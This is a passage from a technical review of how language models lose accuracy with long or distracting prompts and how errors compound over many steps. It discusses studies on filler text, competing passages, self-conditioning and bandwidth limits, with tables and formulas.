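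Newer models also lose accuracy when the prompt contains competing passages. Gupta, Liu and Zou asked four models to extract clauses from a passage of a commercial contract, then added 49 passages from other contracts. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Passage alone | With 49 random passages | With 49 similar passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 40.8 | 29.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.0 | 53.6 | 40.5 |
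| Qwen3-32B | 76.1 | 49.7 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.8 | 45.7 | 37.4 |

Each passage has about 100 words, so the longest prompts contain only about 5,000 words of contract text, a tiny part of these models' context windows. Contracts share many stock clauses, and a clause from the wrong contract may look like a reasonable answer, so some of the loss may reflect unclear questions. Even so, similar passages lowered every model's score by at least eight points more than the same number of random passages did.

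### Adding length without adding content

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They used four short tasks: adding three numbers from a list of 50, school arithmetic, multiple-choice exam questions and writing short computer programs. They put the evidence at the start of each prompt and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the two.

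In the retrieval test, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and any deviation counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question, Llama recited 97% of the exam questions perfectly, the same as without the essays, but its accuracy on those questions fell from 63% to 39%. The paper's abstract reports drops of 13.9% to 85%, meaning percentage points. In the detailed results, the drops at 30,000 tokens range from 12 to 85 points.

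"Perfect retrieval" is an overstatement for some of the tests. At 30,000 tokens, Mistral's recitation score for exam questions fell by 29 points, and Llama's for the lists of numbers fell by 17. The models also recited the evidence and solved the problems in separate runs, so the test shows that a model can reproduce the evidence on request, but not that it retrieves the evidence while solving a problem.

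Du and colleagues next replaced the essays with blank space, then masked the extra tokens so that the model could not attend to them. In a final version, they put the blank space first and kept the evidence next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost in each case with 30,000 extra tokens.

| Task | Accuracy without extra tokens | Essays between | Blank space between | Masked tokens between | Blank space before the evidence |
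|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 96% | −85 | −48 | −50 | −20 |
| School arithmetic | 88% | −12 | −7 | −20 | −7 |
| Exam questions | 63% | −24 | −20 | −21 | −19 |
| Programming | 57% | −48 | −32 | −50 | −18 |

The model can't attend to masked tokens, so their content can't distract it. They only change the positions of the text around them, putting the question 30,000 positions after the evidence. Du and colleagues relate the loss to a bias in how models learn about position during training, which would make it a weakness of particular models rather than an unavoidable effect of length. Keeping the evidence beside the question greatly reduced the loss on two of the tasks but did not eliminate it.

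In one strange failure, the prompt stated that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1, and that x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, the model correctly wrote that x2 is 100, but then wrote that it had no value for x2 and could not find x3.

The researchers also tried blank space on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude model, without the recitation test. GPT-4o and Gemini still added the three numbers perfectly with 30,000 extra tokens. On the other tasks, GPT-4o lost between one and seven points, while Gemini lost two to four on two tasks and gained six on school arithmetic. The Claude results are hard to trust. The model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text but Claude 3.5 in the table, and the rows for adding numbers and for programming are identical. Claude also loses 68 points on the exam questions in the table, but no more than six on any other task.

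Du and colleagues propose having the model recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem from a new prompt containing only that evidence and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school arithmetic from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on questions about collections of documents. It gained about two points even when the documents took up only 4,000 tokens, so the shorter prompt does not explain all of the benefit. Reciting the right documents also removes the competing ones. The method depends on accurate recitation, and on the document questions the small models recited poorly enough that they did worse than when they answered directly.

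### Removing only the filler

If extra tokens do harm, removing them should help. A common test is to cut text from the middle of a long prompt, but that often removes facts the model needs. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared this approach with a method that uses each dataset's structure to find the necessary material and cuts only the rest.

One of the datasets, BABILong, hides simple statements about people and objects in the text of novels. When Arjmandi shortened the prompts to a quarter of their length by removing text from the middle, only 0.8% of them still contained all the statements. The table gives accuracy for both methods.

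| Model | Full prompt | A quarter left, cut from the middle | A quarter left, statements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

With the statements kept, only the gains for Haiku and Sonnet were statistically significant. The second task was to follow links through a large network, and its prompts were much longer, with a median of about 68,000 tokens. Removing the irrelevant links made no significant difference to any of the four models' results. The third task was to reproduce an earlier reply from a long conversation. Sonnet did significantly worse when the other turns were removed, perhaps because they provided useful context.

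Arjmandi says that Opus and GPT-5.5 did not improve on BABILong because they were already at their ceiling. This is plausible for GPT-5.5 but not for Opus, which got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. The novel text used as filler seems to have harmed Opus, and removing most of it didn't help. On questions that require two facts, Opus answered 18 of 20 correctly with no filler, 8 of 20 when the prompt had 32,000 tokens, and 7 of 20 after Arjmandi cut three quarters of the text from the 32,000-token prompts. These samples are small, though, and the questions may differ between lengths.

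The method also keeps every statement about people and objects, including those irrelevant to the question. It therefore shortens the prompt but leaves in the irrelevant statements that compete most closely with the relevant ones. The Claude models could write at most 256 tokens, and only the first line of the response counted, so they had little opportunity to reason in writing. GPT-5.5 had a limit of 2,048 tokens, including reasoning tokens, which may partly explain why it did so well.

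### Whether tokens alone do harm

The best evidence that filler itself lowers accuracy comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It includes the blank-space results and a second experiment by Gao and colleagues, which used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024. They shortened prompts from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the share of on-topic passages at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the prompts got shorter, along much the same curve for all three shares. A 27,000-token prompt with 80% on-topic passages contains about as much competing text as a 110,000-token prompt with 20%, yet the shorter prompt gave better results, so the difference must come from the extra filler.

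Other results suggest that extra tokens alone can do little harm. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports on prompts that ask a model to process many items at once. Adding meaningless sentences to each item, which raised the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens, barely changed accuracy. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts in condensed versions of Balzac's novels. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 99% of them in prompts of a million tokens, and DeepSeek V3.2 found 99% at its limit of 128,000 tokens.

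These findings are compatible if the harm from a longer prompt depends on how well training prepared the model for distant text and on what the model must do with that text. Looking up a fact is the easiest case. Combining facts without written reasoning is harder, which would explain why Opus 4.7 failed on two-fact questions in 32,000 tokens while Gemini looked up facts without trouble in much longer prompts.

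Many apparent effects of length also include the effect of competitors, meaning text that resembles what the model needs. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that longer programs lowered accuracy even when depth and length were uncorrelated, but longer programs also contain more competing rules and facts. The result applies to the documents users usually work with, which are full of related material, but it can't show that blank tokens would also lower accuracy.

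### Larger and newer models

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models handle text they can ignore better than smaller ones do. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three Qwen3 models in CogLoadBench with extra problems and with mixed-up statements.

| Model | Maths, from 1 problem to 50 | Analogy, from 1 problem to 20 | Maths, statements mixed across problems |
|---|---|---|---|
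| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 → 80.0 | 54.5 → 31.0 | 94.5 → 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0 → 83.5 | 56.5 → 36.5 | 95.0 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.5 → 91.0 | 98.0 → 50.0 | 98.0 → 65.0 |

The 14-billion-parameter model lost almost no accuracy when the prompt included 49 irrelevant maths problems. It lost 48 points on analogies, twice as many as the smallest model, although it still had the highest score. Its score had much further to fall, because the smaller models already got nearly half of the analogies wrong without distractors. Larger models also did not consistently lose less accuracy from mixed-up statements in maths. These are only three models, and measuring the trend better would require models that start from the same accuracy.

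The comparison between generations is also mixed. Gao and colleagues saw the same steep initial drop in Qwen3-Next-80B, which is newer than the other two models in their main comparison and ten times their size. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili found wide differences among four models of about the same age. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were nearly perfect, but GPT-5 mini found 89% of the facts at its limit of 272,000 tokens, and Claude Haiku 4.5 found 68% at 175,000. Haiku got 48% right on questions that required an inference from the facts.

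In the same experiment's test of scattered facts, GPT-5 mini answered all ten questions when the facts lay mostly near the two ends of the prompt and none when they clustered in the middle. The researchers report a very small probability that this difference was due to chance, but they gave only one quiz per arrangement, so the ten answers were not independent.

Among still newer models, GPT-5.5 was almost unharmed by the text from novels in BABILong, while *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that irrelevant input makes Qwen3.5-27B write shorter reasoning. Competitors are a more persistent problem than filler. On the contract questions, random passages from other contracts lowered GPT-5's score by 28 points, about as much as they lowered Qwen3-14B's. On questions about scientific papers, adding six unrelated papers lowered GPT-5's score by 13 points and Qwen3-14B's by 29.

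## How errors build up over many steps

Heavier loads, out-of-date values and competing text make a model more likely to get a single step wrong. In a long task, even a small error rate per step adds up, because each step uses the result of the one before. Under the simplest account, every step has the same chance of error, independent of the other steps. Comparing real models with this account helps show whether length makes each step harder or only adds more steps where an error can happen.

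### Success rates and horizon lengths

If p is the per-step accuracy, the probability of getting two steps right is p × p, and the probability of getting n steps right is pⁿ. A model with 99% per-step accuracy therefore completes 10 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

The same formula gives the horizon length H, the longest task that a model completes at a required success rate s. Setting pᴴ equal to s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so:

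H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Required success rate | Horizon at p = 99% | Horizon at p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| 80% | 22 steps | 223 steps |
| 99% | 1 step | 10 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% removes nine tenths of the errors and makes the horizon ten times as long, whatever overall success rate is required. The length of the horizon still depends heavily on that rate. At 99.9% per-step accuracy, a task can run for nearly 700 steps if the user accepts failure half of the time, but only ten if the user needs 99% reliability.

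When accuracy is high, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the feasible task length grows exponentially. A model whose accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% doubles its horizon each time, even though the second gain in accuracy is smaller.

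### What correction changes

The formula assumes that per-step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent of one another and that the model never recovers from a mistake. A two-state model drops the last assumption. At any point, the working is either right or wrong. In each step, right working goes wrong with probability e, and wrong working becomes right again with probability r. If aₙ is the probability that the working is right after n steps, then:

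aₙ = (1 − e) × aₙ₋₁ + r × (1 − aₙ₋₁)

For a task that starts out right, the solution is:

aₙ = r / (e + r) + e / (e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With r = 0, this reduces to the original formula, (1 − e)ⁿ. When r is above zero, the probability of success levels off at r / (e + r) instead of falling towards zero. The table shows the probability that the working is right when the error rate is 1% per step.

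| Chance of recovery per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 37% | 1% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 92% | 83% | 83% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A modest ability to recover from errors barely extends the horizon unless the required success rate is low. With a 5% chance of recovery per step, the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to unlimited, but the 90% horizon rises only from 10 steps to 14, and the 99% horizon is still a single step. To stay at 99% indefinitely, the model would have to repair 99% of its mistakes in the next step.

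A model's chance of recovering from an error depends partly on the task. A mistake in a running total remains until somebody finds it, whereas a mistake about the colour of a person's hat may disappear when that person puts on a new one. Recovery also depends on whether the model gets outside feedback. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, models that check their reasoning without such feedback do not reliably improve it and can make it worse.

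Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, directly measured whether a model recovers from an error. Qwen3-8B worked through a list of records without written reasoning, numbering each one. At around the hundredth record, Serval added ten to the number in the model's previous answer. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs, but this help came from an experimenter who knew the right number.

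### Objections to exponential decay

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2023 that language models are unsuited to long outputs, because any fixed error rate per token makes a long correct answer exponentially unlikely. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens do not all carry the same risk. They cite evidence that only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context. Grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest. If a text of n tokens has k of these key tokens, their formula is:

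probability of a correct text ≈ (1 − key error rate)ᵏ × (1 − other error rate)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If every token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance of being entirely correct. If only 90 of those tokens carry that risk and the others are always right, the chance is 40%.

The difference is huge, but the decay is still exponential if key tokens remain 9% of the text. It stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that it does, but they also describe the share as stable and acknowledge that they have not fitted the formula to data. Their objection is also weaker when n counts necessary steps instead of tokens. In the original hat puzzle, every update matters, so none can be left out of n.

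Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, challenge the idea that success falls exponentially with the number of steps. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. At 99% accuracy per call, pⁿ predicts a 14% success rate. The model produced the correct code in 21 of the 34 runs that finished, or 62%.

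Pai and Xian conclude that long horizons are not a fundamental barrier. But pⁿ also gives a 62% success rate if per-call accuracy is 99.75%, so the result is evidence of a low error rate, not of a departure from pⁿ. Another 71 runs produced no code, although some were development runs that the researchers aborted. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate drops to 20% and the implied per-call accuracy to 99.2%.

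The timing of the failures is better evidence against a constant error rate. Nearly half of the unfinished runs stopped within the first 24 calls, and seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight of MD5's 64 rounds. Independent errors at a constant rate would be spread far more evenly.

Success can also fall faster than the formula predicts, as it did for Claude Opus 5 in the coding test by Kim and colleagues. Researchers have to measure individual steps to explain such a gap.

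### A running sum that needs no planning

Sinha and colleagues designed a task made up of easy steps. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the user names one or more words, and the model adds their numbers to a running total. If the user first names "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the total is 57. If the user then names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total becomes −39. Because the model is given both the knowledge and the plan, any failure must come from carrying out the plan.

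The main test used one word per turn and seven models from the Qwen3 family (4 to 32 billion parameters) and the Gemma 3 family (4 to 27 billion). The models had to give the total directly, without written reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect start.

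Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, even though the task requires little knowledge and the mid-sized models could already do a single step. The benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off, although neither family had more than four sizes.

Some mistakes were formatting errors. Sinha and colleagues found these in around 10% of answers for most models and call that rate low. In a test where one bad answer ruins a run, 10% per turn would be high, unless most of the errors came from the same few runs. Qwen3-8B had a higher rate, often because it wrote out the addition where it should have given only the total.

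In separate tests, the models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. When the user supplied each number and the model kept a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when the model also had to look up the number. The hardest version therefore combined a lookup, an addition and a changing total in one step, the kind of working-memory load that Hou and colleagues found difficult in their point-scoring puzzles. Here load determined the error rate on each turn, and runs with more turns were less likely to finish without an error.

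### Earlier mistakes in the context

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns fell as runs got longer. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so carrying an old mistake forward doesn't by itself explain the fall. The cause could be the growing context or the mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any drop in accuracy from turn 1 had to come from length. Any further drop with a history of the same length but more errors had to come from those errors.

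Even with a correct history, accuracy on turn 100 was below its starting level. It fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history grew, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger model size helped only with the first decline. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as it filled with errors.

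Models probably make more mistakes after earlier ones because training rewards them for predicting how a text continues, and a conversation full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) had already proposed something similar. In that paper, two models often got the last digit of an arithmetic answer wrong when they wrote the whole answer themselves, but became more accurate when the digits before it were correct.

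Self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, cannot cause the first mistake in a run. It therefore can't shorten the horizon as Sinha and colleagues define it, because their definition counts only runs without mistakes. If the error rate rises before the first mistake, the cause must be something else, such as the longer context. Self-conditioning matters in tasks that tolerate some errors or let the model correct them, because one mistake can then lead to several.

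A simple formula in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows the size of this effect. If the error rate is q with a clean history, and each past error adds c to the rate for every later step, then the average rate at step t is:

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

The paper does not estimate c from data. If q is 0.1% and each error raises the error rate by one percentage point, the average error rate reaches 1.2% by step 250, twelve times the initial rate. A run of 250 steps then contains 1.1 errors on average, compared with 0.25 if past errors had no effect. In both cases, 78% of runs contain no errors.

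The model stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only its most recent turns, which hid its older mistakes. They could drop the earlier turns in this task because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. Dropping them also shortens the context, so this result alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from hiding the mistakes or from the shorter context. *LEAD* (2026) compares cutting the context with isolating each step of long puzzles, and attributes most of the improvement to the isolation.

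Asking the models to recheck their previous total before each turn worked less well. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their steps did better at first, but the checks soon filled the context window. Qwen3 models in thinking mode barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in agents by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. They estimate that failures resembling self-conditioning make up about 20% of those in GAIA (a set of questions for AI assistants), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% in ALFWorld (a simulated household). These estimates are rough, because an agent that repeats a useless search may be imitating its earlier mistake or may have failed to find a better option.

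### Rising error rates in other tasks

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found that earlier errors had the same influence in a task without a running total. The model must replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, swapping A with T and C with G. Each letter of the answer depends on only one letter of the prompt, so changing earlier letters of the answer does not change the correct next letter. The researchers introduced or fixed errors in a partial answer, then had the model produce the next letter again.

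Errors anywhere in the partial answer made the next letter less likely to be right. The overall share of errors had roughly twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters, so copying recent text doesn't fully explain the influence. Corrupting the partial answer also changed accuracy more than correcting it did.

Amit and colleagues also estimated the effect of length by comparing answers with the same share of earlier errors. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, but 95% of the drop occurred within the first 67 letters. They describe this as a bounded background effect, with earlier errors as the main influence. The effect doesn't look small, though, because controlling for earlier errors only reduced the estimated drop from 0.50 to 0.43. The estimate is also less secure than the one for errors, since they did not vary length directly. They score letters by position, so a model that skips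 one letter gets most of the later ones wrong, which could look like an effect of length.

Serval's experiment shows how length can raise the error rate without self-conditioning. Qwen3-8B had to number 400 records and identify those whose codes had appeared before. The share of runs without a mistake falls over time even if the error rate is constant, so Serval measured the hazard, the error rate among runs that have not yet failed. For repeated codes, the hazard rose from about 2 errors per 1,000 steps in the first half of the list to 11 in the second. It also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, although that comparison is based on eight errors.

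The second half of the list contained repeats after gaps of 150 or 300 records, and the model missed many of them. It was no worse than before at spotting repeats after a short gap. Across all 20 runs, it mistook new codes for old ones once in the first half and 39 times in the second. As codes accumulate, there are more to confuse with a new one, so length increases the working-memory load of each decision.

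Numbering the records does not become harder in this way, and the model made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. But when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, while its handling of the current record hardly changed. Two parts of the same answer can have very different error rates, and irrelevant text can cause errors in the part that had seemed reliable.

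Larger models were much better at recognising repeats. After step 173, first errors of this kind occurred at a rate of 13 per 1,000 steps for Qwen3-8B, 1.6 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The difference between the two larger models could be due to chance.

### What thinking changes

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, which turns them into reasoning models. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

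The thinking models did not refer back to their previous answers in their reasoning. Presumably they recalculated the total from the words, so an earlier wrong total would not have affected them. The result may therefore show that thinking let the models avoid using their earlier mistakes, without showing that they would resist mistakes they had to build on. The models also could not see their reasoning from earlier turns, because the software removed it.

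Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, show that errors can still mislead reasoning models. They gave models one wrong solution to a problem, asked them to check it and then had them solve the problem. Across four sets of competition mathematics problems, the wrong solution lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 52% to 36% and gpt-oss-20b's from 51% to 18%. Telling a model that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle, the models' new attempts also resembled the wrong solution in structure.

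The strongest models' average scores fell much less, from 86% to 83% for GPT-5 and from 96% to 94% for Gemini 3 Pro. These averages are imprecise because each set contains only 10 to 21 problems, chosen because good open models solved them on some attempts and failed on others. A wrong solution to the same problem is also more likely to mislead a model than an old total is. Still, the contrast with the running sum suggests that thinking reduces the effect of earlier errors mainly when the model can start over.

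Thinking also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest single list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than about six words. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model built on DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The last two columns of the table apply the formula for horizon length to these results.

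| Model | Words added at 80% success | Implied errors per 10,000 steps | Implied horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 | 98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 5 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 6 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 19 | 5 |

The 99% horizons are extrapolations, and they hold only if errors are independent and equally likely at every step. The measured figures are uncertain too, because each of these models had only 20 to 50 attempts at a given length. The output budget was 32,000 tokens, or fewer than 15 per word for a list of 2,176 words. Sinha and colleagues say they made sure this was enough, but it left GPT-5 little room to check its work. All four models date from 2025, so the step counts are not a guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

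A long sum is also easier than it appears, because the order of the additions doesn't matter and a model can split the list into groups and add up each one separately. Sinha and colleagues therefore tried chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which a model has to multiply in order and which are believed to be harder to process in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but with it they again completed much longer chains.

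### The error rate per update in CogniLoad

The compounding formula also helps to interpret results on the logic puzzles by Kaiser and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 89% of puzzles with 20 updates, 66% with 50, 48% with 100 and 27% with 250. Even a constant error rate per update would produce a steep fall, so the decline alone doesn't show that the model copes badly with length.

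A solver that has lost track can still guess correctly. The answer is one of three possible values in the easiest puzzles and one of as many as eleven in the hardest, so random guesses would be right about 19% of the time on average. If a solver guesses whenever it has made a mistake, its accuracy after N updates is:

accuracy = 0.19 + 0.81 × pᴺ

For 50 updates, pᴺ is (0.66 − 0.19) / 0.81, or 0.58. The fiftieth root of 0.58 is 0.989, so the implied error rate is 1.1% per update. The table shows error rates for five models, calculated the same way and expressed as errors per 1,000 updates.

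| Model | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 7 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| o3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The error rate per update for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is nearly constant across lengths. A fixed rate of 1% would predict accuracies of 85%, 68%, 49% and 26%, all within four points of the measured values. Most of the fall in accuracy is therefore what one would expect if the model handled every update equally well and longer problems just had more updates. The token cap has little effect on this model, accounting for only 80 of its 2,566 failures at the longest length.

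By contrast, the implied error rate of the other DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-R1, nearly triples between 50 and 250 updates. If the rate had stayed at its 50-update level, the model would have solved 54% of the longest puzzles instead of 27%. The rates for o3 and GPT-5 also rise after 100 updates. GPT-5 hit the token cap in 32 of its 84 failures at 250 updates, but without those runs, its rate is still 0.9 errors per 1,000 updates, nearly twice the rate at 100. For these models, longer puzzles seem to make an error more likely at each update. It is unclear from the puzzles whether the cause is the longer context, earlier slips in the reasoning or shorter working for each update.

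These are error rates for the final answer, and the models probably make more mistakes along the way. If a solver has the wrong colour for Paul's socks, a later update to his socks can erase the mistake. The question also concerns only one attribute, so mistakes about the others often go unnoticed. As in the two-state model, erased mistakes would make accuracy level off, which lowers the implied error rate for long puzzles. The estimate at 250 updates is also fragile because 27% is only eight points above guessing.

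Averaging over difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose half of the puzzles have an error rate of 0.3% per update and the other half 3%. Ignoring guesses, the average accuracy implies a rate of 1.5% at 20 updates but only 0.6% at 250, because nearly all the successes in the longest puzzles come from the easy half. The error rate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B could therefore be rising within each level of difficulty even though its row in the table is flat, and the increases for the three strongest models may be larger than the table shows.

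## How written reasoning trades memory load for length

A model's error rate depends partly on how much of its working it writes down. Writing out the steps greatly improved results on both Hou and colleagues' point-scoring puzzles and Sinha and colleagues' running sums.

Writing down a result reduces working-memory load because the model can read it back as one item instead of deriving it again from everything before it. But each written result also leaves an old value in the context, gives the model another chance to make an error, and uses some of the output budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of output budget in most of its attempts at the longest CogniLoad puzzles.

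To illustrate how these risks can balance, we can use invented numbers. Suppose a task has 60 updates, the model combines m of them in each written step, and a step goes wrong with probability 0.4% + 0.1% × m². The 0.4% is the risk of writing any step at all, and the 0.1% × m² is the added risk from memory load.

| Updates per written step | Written steps | Error rate per step | Chance of no errors |
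|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.5% | 74% |
| 2 | 30 | 0.8% | 79% |
| 3 | 20 | 1.3% | 77% |
| 6 | 10 | 4.0% | 66% |
| 10 | 6 | 10.4% | 52% |

With these numbers, the model does best if it writes a result after every second update. Waiting longer overloads its working memory, while writing after every update adds risk of error and reduces the load only slightly.

### A machine with limited bandwidth

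In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that a language model can accurately pass only a little information from earlier tokens to the position where it computes the next one. They formalise this memory limit with an idealised machine, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO).

Cut the input at any point into a first part, the prefix, and a second part, the suffix. The machine must answer from three things:

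- the whole suffix
- a summary of the prefix, at most a bits long, which the machine has to prepare without knowing the suffix
- at most b individual tokens from the prefix, which it can choose after seeing the suffix.

The summary can't depend on the suffix because each position in a transformer can access only the text before it. The answer must be correct wherever the input is split into prefix and suffix. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed bandwidths a and b are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard if the bandwidth has to grow with the input.

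Looking up the symbol at a given position is easy, because the machine only has to fetch one token. Deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros, a problem called Majority, is hard. The symbols after the cut could change the answer, so the summary has to include the number of ones so far. If the cut falls after 100 symbols, there are 101 possible counts, and storing one takes 7 bits. After a million symbols, it takes 20 bits. Fetching individual symbols hardly helps, because the machine can infer little about the total from a few of them.

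| Problem | Question | Class | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Which symbol is at this position? | easy | 1 token |
| Equality | Are these two strings the same? | easy | 1 bit and 1 token |
| Match2 | Does any earlier number, added to the last one, give a multiple of m? | easy | 1 token |
| Majority | Are there more ones than zeros? | hard | grows with the logarithm of the length |
| Match3 | Do any two earlier numbers, added to the last one, give a multiple of m? | hard | bits × tokens grows with the length |
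| Reachability | Is there a route from one point of a network to another? | hard | grows with the number of links |

The division fits the experiments on memory load fairly well. Looking up the task assigned to a name is a form of Index. A running total depends on many items at once, as Majority does. Reachability includes checking whether a conclusion follows from a chain of if-then rules.

Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models without reasoning on inputs of up to 200 items. Most models stayed accurate on the easy problems at every length, but none did better than guessing on the hard problems at length 200. The models were also much better at finding the one negative review in a set of hotel reviews (a version of Index) than at judging whether most reviews were positive (a version of Majority).

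For 200 symbols, however, Majority needs a summary of only 8 bits. A large model's activations can hold far more, and in theory a transformer can compute a majority directly. The limit therefore probably comes from what models learn to do rather than how much their activations can hold. Schnabel and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and suggest that low bandwidth may even help models generalise.

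### Turning a hard problem into easy steps

Written reasoning lets the machine use its own output as further input. For Majority, it can write down the number of ones minus the number of zeros so far after each symbol. For the string 1 0 1 1 0, it writes 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, and the final 1 means that the string has more ones than zeros. Each new number depends on only two tokens, the previous number and the next symbol, regardless of the string's length. The memory load therefore stays constant while the length of the reasoning grows with the input.

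Schnabel and colleagues proved that this works for every yes-or-no question that a computer program can settle. A 2-bit summary and 3 fetched tokens are enough at each step. Their proof simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that changes one symbol on a tape at a time. The BAPO writes out the whole tape after each operation, and the next operation depends on only a few of those symbols. Rewriting the tape each time makes the reasoning long. A computation of 1,000 operations on a tape of 100 symbols takes roughly 100,000 tokens.

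Reasoning also helped real models on the hard problems, if they could write enough. With a suggested limit of 250 words, GPT-4o and the other standard models improved modestly, mainly on small inputs. OpenAI's o3 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well without a limit, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens on one problem.

### How much writing a problem needs

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues proved in *Reasoning About Reasoning* (2026) that the number of reasoning tokens a BAPO with fixed bandwidth needs to solve Majority, Match3 or Reachability grows at least in proportion to the size of the input.

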